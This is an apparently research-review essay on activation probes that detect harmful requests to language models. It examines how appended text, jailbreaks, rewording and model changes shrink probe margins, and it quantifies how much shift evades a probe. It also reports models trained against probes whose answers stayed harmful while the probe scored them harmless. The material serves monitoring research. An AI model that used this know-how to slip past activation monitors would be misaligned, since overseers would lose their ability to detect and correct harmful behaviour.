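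### Appended text that helps the probe

Appended text can also make harmful requests easier to detect. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short fixed text after every message, harmful or harmless, and trained a new linear probe on the last token of that text. They tested each probe on a collection of messages not used to train it. The table gives the change in AUC, in percentage points, compared with a probe without added text.

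| David and Fomin: added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| A request to read carefully | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A request to classify the message as A or B | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| A request to classify it as malicious or benign | 3.8 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

The meaningless labels A and B helped about as much as the real ones, except at a strict threshold. When only 1 percent of harmless messages could be flagged, detection on Llama was about 28 points higher with the real class names than with A and B.

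On Gemma, David and Fomin computed a malicious direction for each collection by subtracting the harmless average from the malicious one. Without added text, these directions were nearly unrelated, with a mean cosine of 0.18. Adding a request to classify raised the mean cosine to 0.90. A direction computed from all collections but one separated malicious from harmless examples in the remaining collection with an AUC of 0.74 without added text and about 0.93 with the request. Any added text, even the unrelated fact, was enough to produce this improvement in AUC.

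Suppose each of Gemma's directions consists of a shared part and an unrelated part specific to the collection. Without the added text, the mean cosine between directions is 0.18, which gives each a cosine of about 0.42 with the shared part. With the added text, the mean is 0.90, which gives about 0.95. A shift of 5 units against the shared part would then lower the score along a typical collection's direction by 2.1 units without the added text and by 4.7 with it. So the alignment that helps one probe work on new kinds of attack would also make a single shift more effective at lowering the scores for all of them. This calculation doesn't show whether any text produces such a shift.

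Llama and Qwen started with well-aligned directions (AUCs of 0.93 and 0.96), and the added text hardly changed them. David and Fomin attribute the small detection gains on those models to this. That explanation fits Qwen but not Llama, which gained the most from the request to classify, so alignment can't be the whole reason the text helps.

This is the clearest case of appended text adding content that reorganises a probe's input. The text was the same for every message, so it carried no information about harm, but it still changed how well a single direction worked for all kinds of harm. Gemma had no common malicious direction at the end of the plain message, and so no common "benign" one, but it had both about 30 tokens later. Whether a model has a "benign" direction may therefore depend on the readout position and the text just before it.

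### Do disguised requests look abnormal?

Three studies of jailbreaks bear on whether activations leave both classes. At first sight they suggest not.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, projected activations into a small subspace, fitted one bell curve to harmless instructions and another to harmful ones, and computed

risk = distance² from the harmless centre − distance² from the harmful centre

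using Mahalanobis distances. At the end of the prompt, jailbreaks often scored in the same range as harmless inputs, and they drifted into the harmful region as the model wrote its answer. But the subtraction hides the very thing at issue. An activation with squared distances of 2 and 18 has a risk of −16, and so does one with squared distances of 102 and 118, which is far from both classes. The projection also discards anything unusual outside the subspace.

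Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tracked each prompt's nearest neighbours from layer to layer. Harmless prompts stayed among harmless neighbours, while jailbreaks could start near harmful prompts and moved among harmless ones in later layers. An outlier detector trained only on the paths of harmless prompts caught 95 percent of jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B and wrongly flagged 5 percent of ordinary harmless prompts. Jailbreaks therefore took abnormal paths even where their end points looked harmless. However, every activation has a nearest neighbour, however far away, so having harmless neighbours doesn't show that a jailbreak's activation is close to those of harmless prompts.

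*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that activations for jailbreaks and harmless prompts are broadly similar in average size, with small, consistent differences at particular layers. Jailbreaks therefore probably don't grossly disrupt the model's activations, at least on average.

By contrast, *HARC*, an earlier paper, found that rewording harmful requests lowered their harmfulness signal below that of ordinary harmless prompts, much like the score of −8 in the example. Rewording harmless requests in the same way would show whether the style itself lowers the signal.

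The evidence about universal evasion inputs is indirect, because none of these jailbreaks was fitted to fool a probe. It slightly favours added content over the other two explanations, mainly because of the image experiments. Two of the explanations could also apply at once, since a text that takes over the last token's attention would both remove the harm signal and add content.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

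Researchers could record activations for matched harmful and harmless requests, each in four versions: alone, with the evasion text, with random text of the same length, and with ordinary text in the style the evasion text most resembles.

The first quantity to compute is the change in the gap between the two groups:

change in gap = (change in harmful scores) − (change in harmless scores)

With the scores from the example, removing the harm signal lowers harmful requests from 3 to −3 and leaves harmless ones at −3, so the gap shrinks from 6 to 0. Adding content that contributes −6 lowers both groups by 6, so the gap stays at 6. If the text moves every request to the same state at −8, the gap also shrinks to 0, but harmless requests fall by 5, which wouldn't happen if the text only removed a harm signal.

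The signal may remain even if the gap disappears, so the researchers would still need to retrain the probe with the evasion text added to every request. They could then fit an outlier detector to ordinary text in many styles to test whether the probe is detecting real content or a state outside both classes. If the activations with the evasion text lie no further out than those with ordinary text in a similar style, the content interpretation is right. If they lie further out than those with the random text, the probe is confidently classifying a state unlike those it was trained on.

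The last step would test whether the direction affects the model's answers. The researchers could add the average shift caused by the text to the activations of harmful requests, then ask the model whether each request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did for the harmfulness direction. If the answer changed from "Certainly" to "No", and a random shift of equal length did not have the same effect, that would be evidence that the model itself has a "benign" direction. If only the probe's output changed, the direction would be a property of the probe rather than the model.

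## How far apart harmful and harmless representations are

An appended text evades a probe only if it pushes the activation far enough to cross the probe's threshold. The distance required depends on the gap between harmful and harmless activations. "Far apart" can mean several things here, and the same gap can be wide by one measure and narrow by another.

### Four measures of one gap

Suppose a probe's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful requests score 3.3 higher on average than harmless ones. The gap is then 3.3 standard deviations. For two groups with the same spread, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* gives a formula that converts the gap into an AUC:

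AUC = Φ(gap / √2)

As before, Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z. The formula includes √2 because the difference between two random scores has √2 times the standard deviation of a single score. The result is Φ(2.33), or 0.99, so a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one 99 percent of the time.

The same gap looks small compared with the length of the activations. In the earlier Gaussian example, where activations vary equally in 4,096 dimensions, their length is about 64, so the gap of 3.3 is about 5 percent of that length. This probe captures almost none of the variation between requests.

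Measuring the gap as a share of activation length can be misleading for real models, because their activations may share a large component that doesn't depend on the request. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that Gemma 3's activations at the last prompt token have an average length of about 62,000 and cosines of 0.95 to 0.99, so the distance between them mostly tracks their length. In the Gaussian example, adding a shared component of length 360 to every activation would raise the typical cosine between two requests from 0 to about 0.97. The gap would shrink from 5 to 0.9 percent of the length, but the groups would be just as easy to tell apart.

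Evasion depends on how far text can shift a harmful request's representation compared with its margin above the detection threshold. That margin is much smaller than the gap of 3.3 standard deviations between the harmful and harmless averages. To flag only 1 percent of harmless requests, a developer has to set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average, which leaves the average harmful request only 0.97 standard deviations above the threshold.

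| Shift against the probe (standard deviations) | Share of a length of 64 | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 percent | 83 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.8 percent | 68 percent |
| 1 | 1.6 percent | 49 percent |
| 2 | 3.1 percent | 15 percent |
| 3 | 4.7 percent | 2 percent |

If false alarms were limited to 0.1 percent, the rate Cunningham and colleagues used to compare their probes, the average margin would be only 0.21 standard deviations. The probe would catch 58 percent of harmful requests without any shift and 21 percent after a shift of one standard deviation. Most of the gap between harmful and harmless requests goes towards preventing false alarms, so a probe with an excellent AUC can still be easy to evade.

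If a text lowers harmful and harmless scores equally, the AUC stays at 0.99 even though detection falls from 83 to 49 percent. A smaller shift of about 0.4 standard deviations would still lower detection by 12 percentage points in this example. Ordinary typing errors reduced a last-token probe's performance by the same amount in David and colleagues' experiment.

### Gaps in real models

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) measured the gap between harmful and harmless representations in 14 open models. It used 16 pairs of similar prompts, such as how to build a bomb and how to build a birdhouse, and measured the gap along the direction between the average harmful and average harmless representations. Most models with ordinary safety training had gaps of 3.8 to 8.4 standard deviations. Models without it, including base models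 (which have learned only to continue text), had gaps of 0.5 to 1.4.

Messenger acknowledges that this method overstates the gap, because it uses the same prompts to find the direction and to measure the gap along it. If activations varied equally in 4,096 dimensions, two groups of 16 from the same distribution would appear to be 22.6 standard deviations apart along the difference between their averages, although the true gap would be zero. The small gaps in the base models show that real activations don't vary so evenly, so the actual bias must be much smaller. But 16 pairs are still very few, and the 95 percent confidence intervals had a median width of 3.4 standard deviations.

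Models with wider gaps between harmful and harmless representations tended to comply with fewer harmful requests, but the correlation across all 14 models was only moderate (−0.55). One Llama model retrained to be "uncensored" had a gap of 5.45 and still complied with 97 percent of harmful requests.

Sim and Park had far more data, with seven benchmarks and nine models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the average gap for linear probes in the last third of the layers, with all figures on the same scale. The last column gives the AUC calculated with the formula.

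| Sim and Park: prompts tested | Gap (standard deviations) | Corresponding AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The probes' own training prompts | 4.0 | 0.997 |
| New prompts from the same seven benchmarks | 2.2 | 0.94 |
| New prompts from three hard benchmarks among the seven | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| The three hard benchmarks, when absent from training | 1.2 | 0.80 |

Almost half of the gap on training prompts disappears on new prompts from the same benchmarks, which means much of it came from fitting the probes to particular examples. The hard benchmarks contain prompts from real users and hand-labelled prompts. These are often less blatant and may be closer to what a deployed monitor has to judge.

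At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the best single-layer probe caught only 34 percent of harmful prompts, averaged over the nine models. The typical harmful prompt therefore scored below the threshold and needed no evasion text to get past the probe. If the scores followed bell curves with a gap of 2.2, the probe would catch about 44 percent. The actual rate is probably lower because some harmless prompts score much higher than a bell curve would predict, which raises the threshold.

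Sim and Park also examined how the margin changes from layer to layer. They summarised each prompt by the position of its margins (how far on the harmful side, and at how many layers) and by their movement between neighbouring layers. A classifier that used only position reached an AUC of 0.954, compared with 0.900 for one that used only movement towards the harmful side. Combining the two barely helped. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts was only about 5 percent as wide in movement as in position, or 12 percent on hard benchmarks that were absent from training.

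Harmful prompts therefore mostly stay on the harmful side over many layers, which is consistent with the residual stream being a running sum. Monitoring for sudden changes adds little, at least on ordinary prompts.

A simpler probe, the difference in means, separated harmful from harmless prompts by 1.5 standard deviations on training prompts and 1.3 on the hard benchmarks when those were left out of training. The gap for trained linear probes started wider but shrank more, from 4.0 to 1.2. If much of a probe's margin depends on cues specific to its training data, a text may only need to disturb those cues to evade the probe.

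### How much of the gap concerns harm

The representations of two collections of prompts can be far apart because the prompts differ in wording, format or subject. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how much probes rely on such differences in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They trained probes to distinguish well-known collections of harmful prompts from ordinary instructions and questions. On new prompts from the same collections, the probes were almost always right. A much cruder classifier, which used no activations and only counted words and short sequences of words (n-grams), was also between 84 and 100 percent accurate, and usually above 95.

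The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37 percent of these cleaned prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded the cleaned prompts, the figure rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The phrasing that harmful prompts tend to share was enough to make the probes classify a prompt as harmful, even when its content was harmless.

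Individual words had a similar effect. The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that used alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a running Python program. When the probes were trained on one collection of harmful prompts and tested on another, they detected at most 43 percent of the new harmful prompts, and some detected none. Probes at the first, middle and last layers all did badly on unfamiliar prompts, as expected if they learned the same superficial cues.

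These results show what the probes learned, which may be less than the activations contain. The training data had no harmless prompts phrased like harmful ones, so nothing discouraged the probes from relying on phrasing. Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100 percent of the time. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes don't use that knowledge. But they asked only about the original collections, where counting words also works well, so asking about the cleaned prompts would have been a better test.

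*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect of vocabulary. When the researchers removed the words that best predicted the label, the AUC of their probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. Guessing gives 0.5, so the probes were now nearly always scoring harmful prompts below harmless ones.

The gap also depends on which harmless prompts researchers choose for comparison. In the study of probe transfer, Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a benchmark whose harmful and harmless questions deliberately share alarming words, then tested them on prompts from other sources. The probes separated harmful prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.998, but separated the same harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful with an AUC of only 0.67 to 0.84. If the scores follow bell curves, the gap is 2.2 to 4.1 standard deviations in the first comparison and 0.6 to 1.4 in the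 second.

The probes flagged about a third of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3 percent of the ordinary instructions. Still, they detected more than wording. On new types of XSTest question, they reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. Their advantage was smaller on the unfamiliar prompts, and for Llama 3.1 8B it nearly vanished (0.67 against 0.64).

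A harm probe can give very different scores even to two collections of harmless prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their middle-layer probe distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.933, and one harmless collection from another with an AUC of 0.792. If each group's scores follow bell curves of equal width, the group averages are 2.1 and 1.2 standard deviations apart, respectively.

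In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) matched each harmful request with a legitimate one on the same subject and in similar words, to remove differences in topic and style. One pair contrasts deploying malware with analysing it during an authorised investigation. For each of five models, Schwarz first fitted a difference-in-means probe to standard, unmatched collections, where the AUC was at least 0.996. On 70 matched pairs, the AUC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86, which means the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank from about 4 standard deviations to between 0.7 and 1.5.

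With their original thresholds, the probes still caught at least 94 percent of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69 to 99 percent of the legitimate ones, including 69 out of 70 for Llama 3.1 8B. With new thresholds set on matched pairs, 23 to 33 percent of decisions on other pairs were still wrong.

Within a pair, however, the harmful request scored higher than its legitimate partner 83 to 93 percent of the time. This suggests that a dangerous topic raises the scores of both requests, and the harmful action raises one of them further. Suppose medical topics score 0, weapons topics score 4, and a harmful action adds 1. Every harmful request then outscores its partner, but a legitimate question about weapons (4) outscores a harmful medical request (1). No single threshold can separate harmful requests from legitimate ones in this example, even though a harmful action always adds the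 same amount.

A text that evades such a probe might hide the topic without changing the harmful action, so a large part of the "benign" direction could mean "about an innocent subject".

### When the model or the prompts change

A probe can lose some of its margin when developers replace the model it monitors, even without any evasion text. Tsatsos moved probes from base models to their chat and reasoning successors. The safety direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees, but the AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

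A probe's AUC can change little even when the gap it measures between the two groups shrinks considerably. If the groups form round clouds of equal size and the only change is a rotation by an angle θ, the gap along the old probe shrinks to cos θ times its original size. At 35 degrees, the gap of 3.3 in the example would shrink by 18 percent, to 2.7. The AUC would fall only from 0.99 to 0.97, but detection at a 1 percent false-alarm rate would fall from 83 to 65 percent.

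On the reasoning models, the real probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the gap, more than the angle predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it doesn't affect the score. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt began with "How", mostly rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

The base models' probes also weaken Messenger's claim that safety training creates the separation, because they reached an AUC of about 0.9 before any such training. New probes for the successors did only slightly better. Wang and colleagues likewise found little difference between base models and their chat versions. Safety training may increase the difference between the average harmful and harmless representations without making the two much easier for a trained probe to distinguish.

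Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19 to 34 percent of the harmful prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench. If the scores have the same spread in both, the average harmful score was 1.7 to 2.2 standard deviations lower in OR-Bench. Some of that difference may arise because the probe had learned from the XSTest prompts.

The shift between benchmarks was about as large as the 2.2 standard deviations that separate harmful from harmless prompts in Sim and Park's data, even though nobody wrote the OR-Bench prompts to fool a probe. Text optimized to fool a probe should be able to cause larger shifts than ordinary differences in wording, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of adaptive attacks support this.

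### Reading the gap better

The gap is narrow partly because of how it is measured, which developers can change without changing the model. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares three ways of reading harmfulness at the last token of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, averages its similarity scores over all layers and had an AUC of 0.65. The difference in means at a single well-chosen layer raised the AUC to 0.741, and a trained linear probe raised it to 0.806. On the bell-curve scale, the gap grew from 0.5 to 0.9 to 1.2 standard deviations.

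The best way to tell harmful and harmless representations apart depends on how similar the new prompts are to the training data. Sim and Park's trained probes did best on familiar benchmarks, while differences in means did better on the hardest unfamiliar ones. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, their full method, which uses all layers, caught 41 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 34 percent for the best single layer. None of these comparisons involved inputs designed to evade the probe.

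Another option is a boundary with more than one face. A polytope is a region bounded by several flat faces, as a cube is by six. A polytope probe has K weight vectors, computes

z(k) = w(k) · φ(h) + b(k), for k = 1 to K

and flags the activation if any of the K scores is above zero. An activation counts as harmless only if it is on the inner side of every face. In the linear version, φ(h) is the activation itself. In the nonlinear version, it is a list of features computed from the activation, so the boundary in activation space can curve.

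Using a probe with several faces could in principle make universal evasion harder. Suppose there are 16 kinds of harmful request, a different face detects each kind with a margin of 3, and the faces are at right angles. A shift of 3 is enough to evade the probe on any one kind. A single shift that evades it on all 16 must move the activation 3 units across every face, a total distance of 3 × √16 = 12. A shift of only 3 would evade a single linear probe with a margin of 3 on every request. But if one text can hide whatever all the faces rely on, such as phrasing, the extra faces may add little protection.

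### Trying to widen the gap

Polytopes have been tested more thoroughly as a training signal than as a defence against universal texts. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, researchers trained two models that readily answered harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour, so that a probe would classify their answers as harmless. The training also kept each model's responses to ordinary instructions close to its original ones.

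With a fixed probe, the answers remained harmful even once the probe classified them as harmless, so the researchers tried updating the probe after each training step. This made the answers much less harmful, and the versions they selected kept at least 95 percent of the original model's general ability.

On Llama, a nonlinear polytope with 16 faces reduced harmfulness more than a single linear probe did at the same level of ability. The number of faces may not be the reason, since on Mistral changing it from 1 to 64 made little difference, and a single linear probe performed about as well. Several faces seemed to help more in a separate experiment on honesty with Qwen3-14B, where the honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a linear polytope.

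Training did not widen the gap between harmful and harmless representations. The researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models and tested them on labelled answers. The AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models, so the gap stayed close to 1.7 standard deviations. The harmfulness direction did change substantially, with the new probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees from the original ones.

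Harmfulness remained detectable, which is good news for monitoring, but it is less clear what the new probes were detecting. The trained Llama model often reinterpreted harmful requests instead of refusing them, such as by answering a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb" dish. In one such recipe, a newly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but a probe that merely responded to trigger words would also give "bomb" high scores.

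The polytope-trained models also produced much less harmful text under two standard attacks, and the Llama version did better than the original Llama 3 8B Instruct. The researchers warn that this doesn't establish security, because the attacks were "not adaptive to the probe intervention". Attackers have defeated activation-based defences before when they knew about them. The two attacks also targeted the model's answers, so they don't show whether a polytope monitor would resist text designed to evade it.

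### What a successful evasion shows

A text evades a probe when it shifts the score by more than the probe's margin at the tokens the probe reads. The gap between harmful and harmless inputs can still be wide. In the example with a gap of 3.3 standard deviations, a text that lowers all scores by 2 standard deviations reduces detection from 83 to 15 percent. The two groups are still 3.3 apart, so lowering the threshold by 2 would restore the original performance on inputs with the text.

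Showing that the harmful and harmless classes themselves overlap would require much more evidence. Appended text could make them overlap only at the tokens after the request, so anyone claiming overlap has to specify the token position where they read the representations.

To demonstrate overlap at the last token, researchers would have to show that probes, including nonlinear ones, do little better than chance at every layer even after being retrained with the evasion text attached to every request. The retraining would need many examples, because a probe fitted to too few can make well-separated classes seem to overlap. In the Gaussian example with 4,096 dimensions and a true gap of 3.3, a difference in means computed from 100 requests of each kind has an AUC of about 0.79 on new requests, compared with about 0.98 when it is computed from 2,000 of each kind.

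Even if the representations of harmful and harmless requests were indistinguishable at the last token, the model might not have lost the distinction, because it can still draw on the request directly as it writes its reply. To show that the model had lost it, researchers would also have to find that it responds the same way to matched harmful and harmless requests when the evasion text is attached.

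Schwarz's matched pairs come closest to such a test, although they involve no evasion text. The original probes produced heavily overlapping scores for harmful and legitimate requests. Schwarz then trained new probes on matched pairs for three of the models, and these probes separated the two kinds of request. So the activations in those models still differed between harmful and legitimate requests, and the scores overlapped because of the direction along which the original probes measured the activations.
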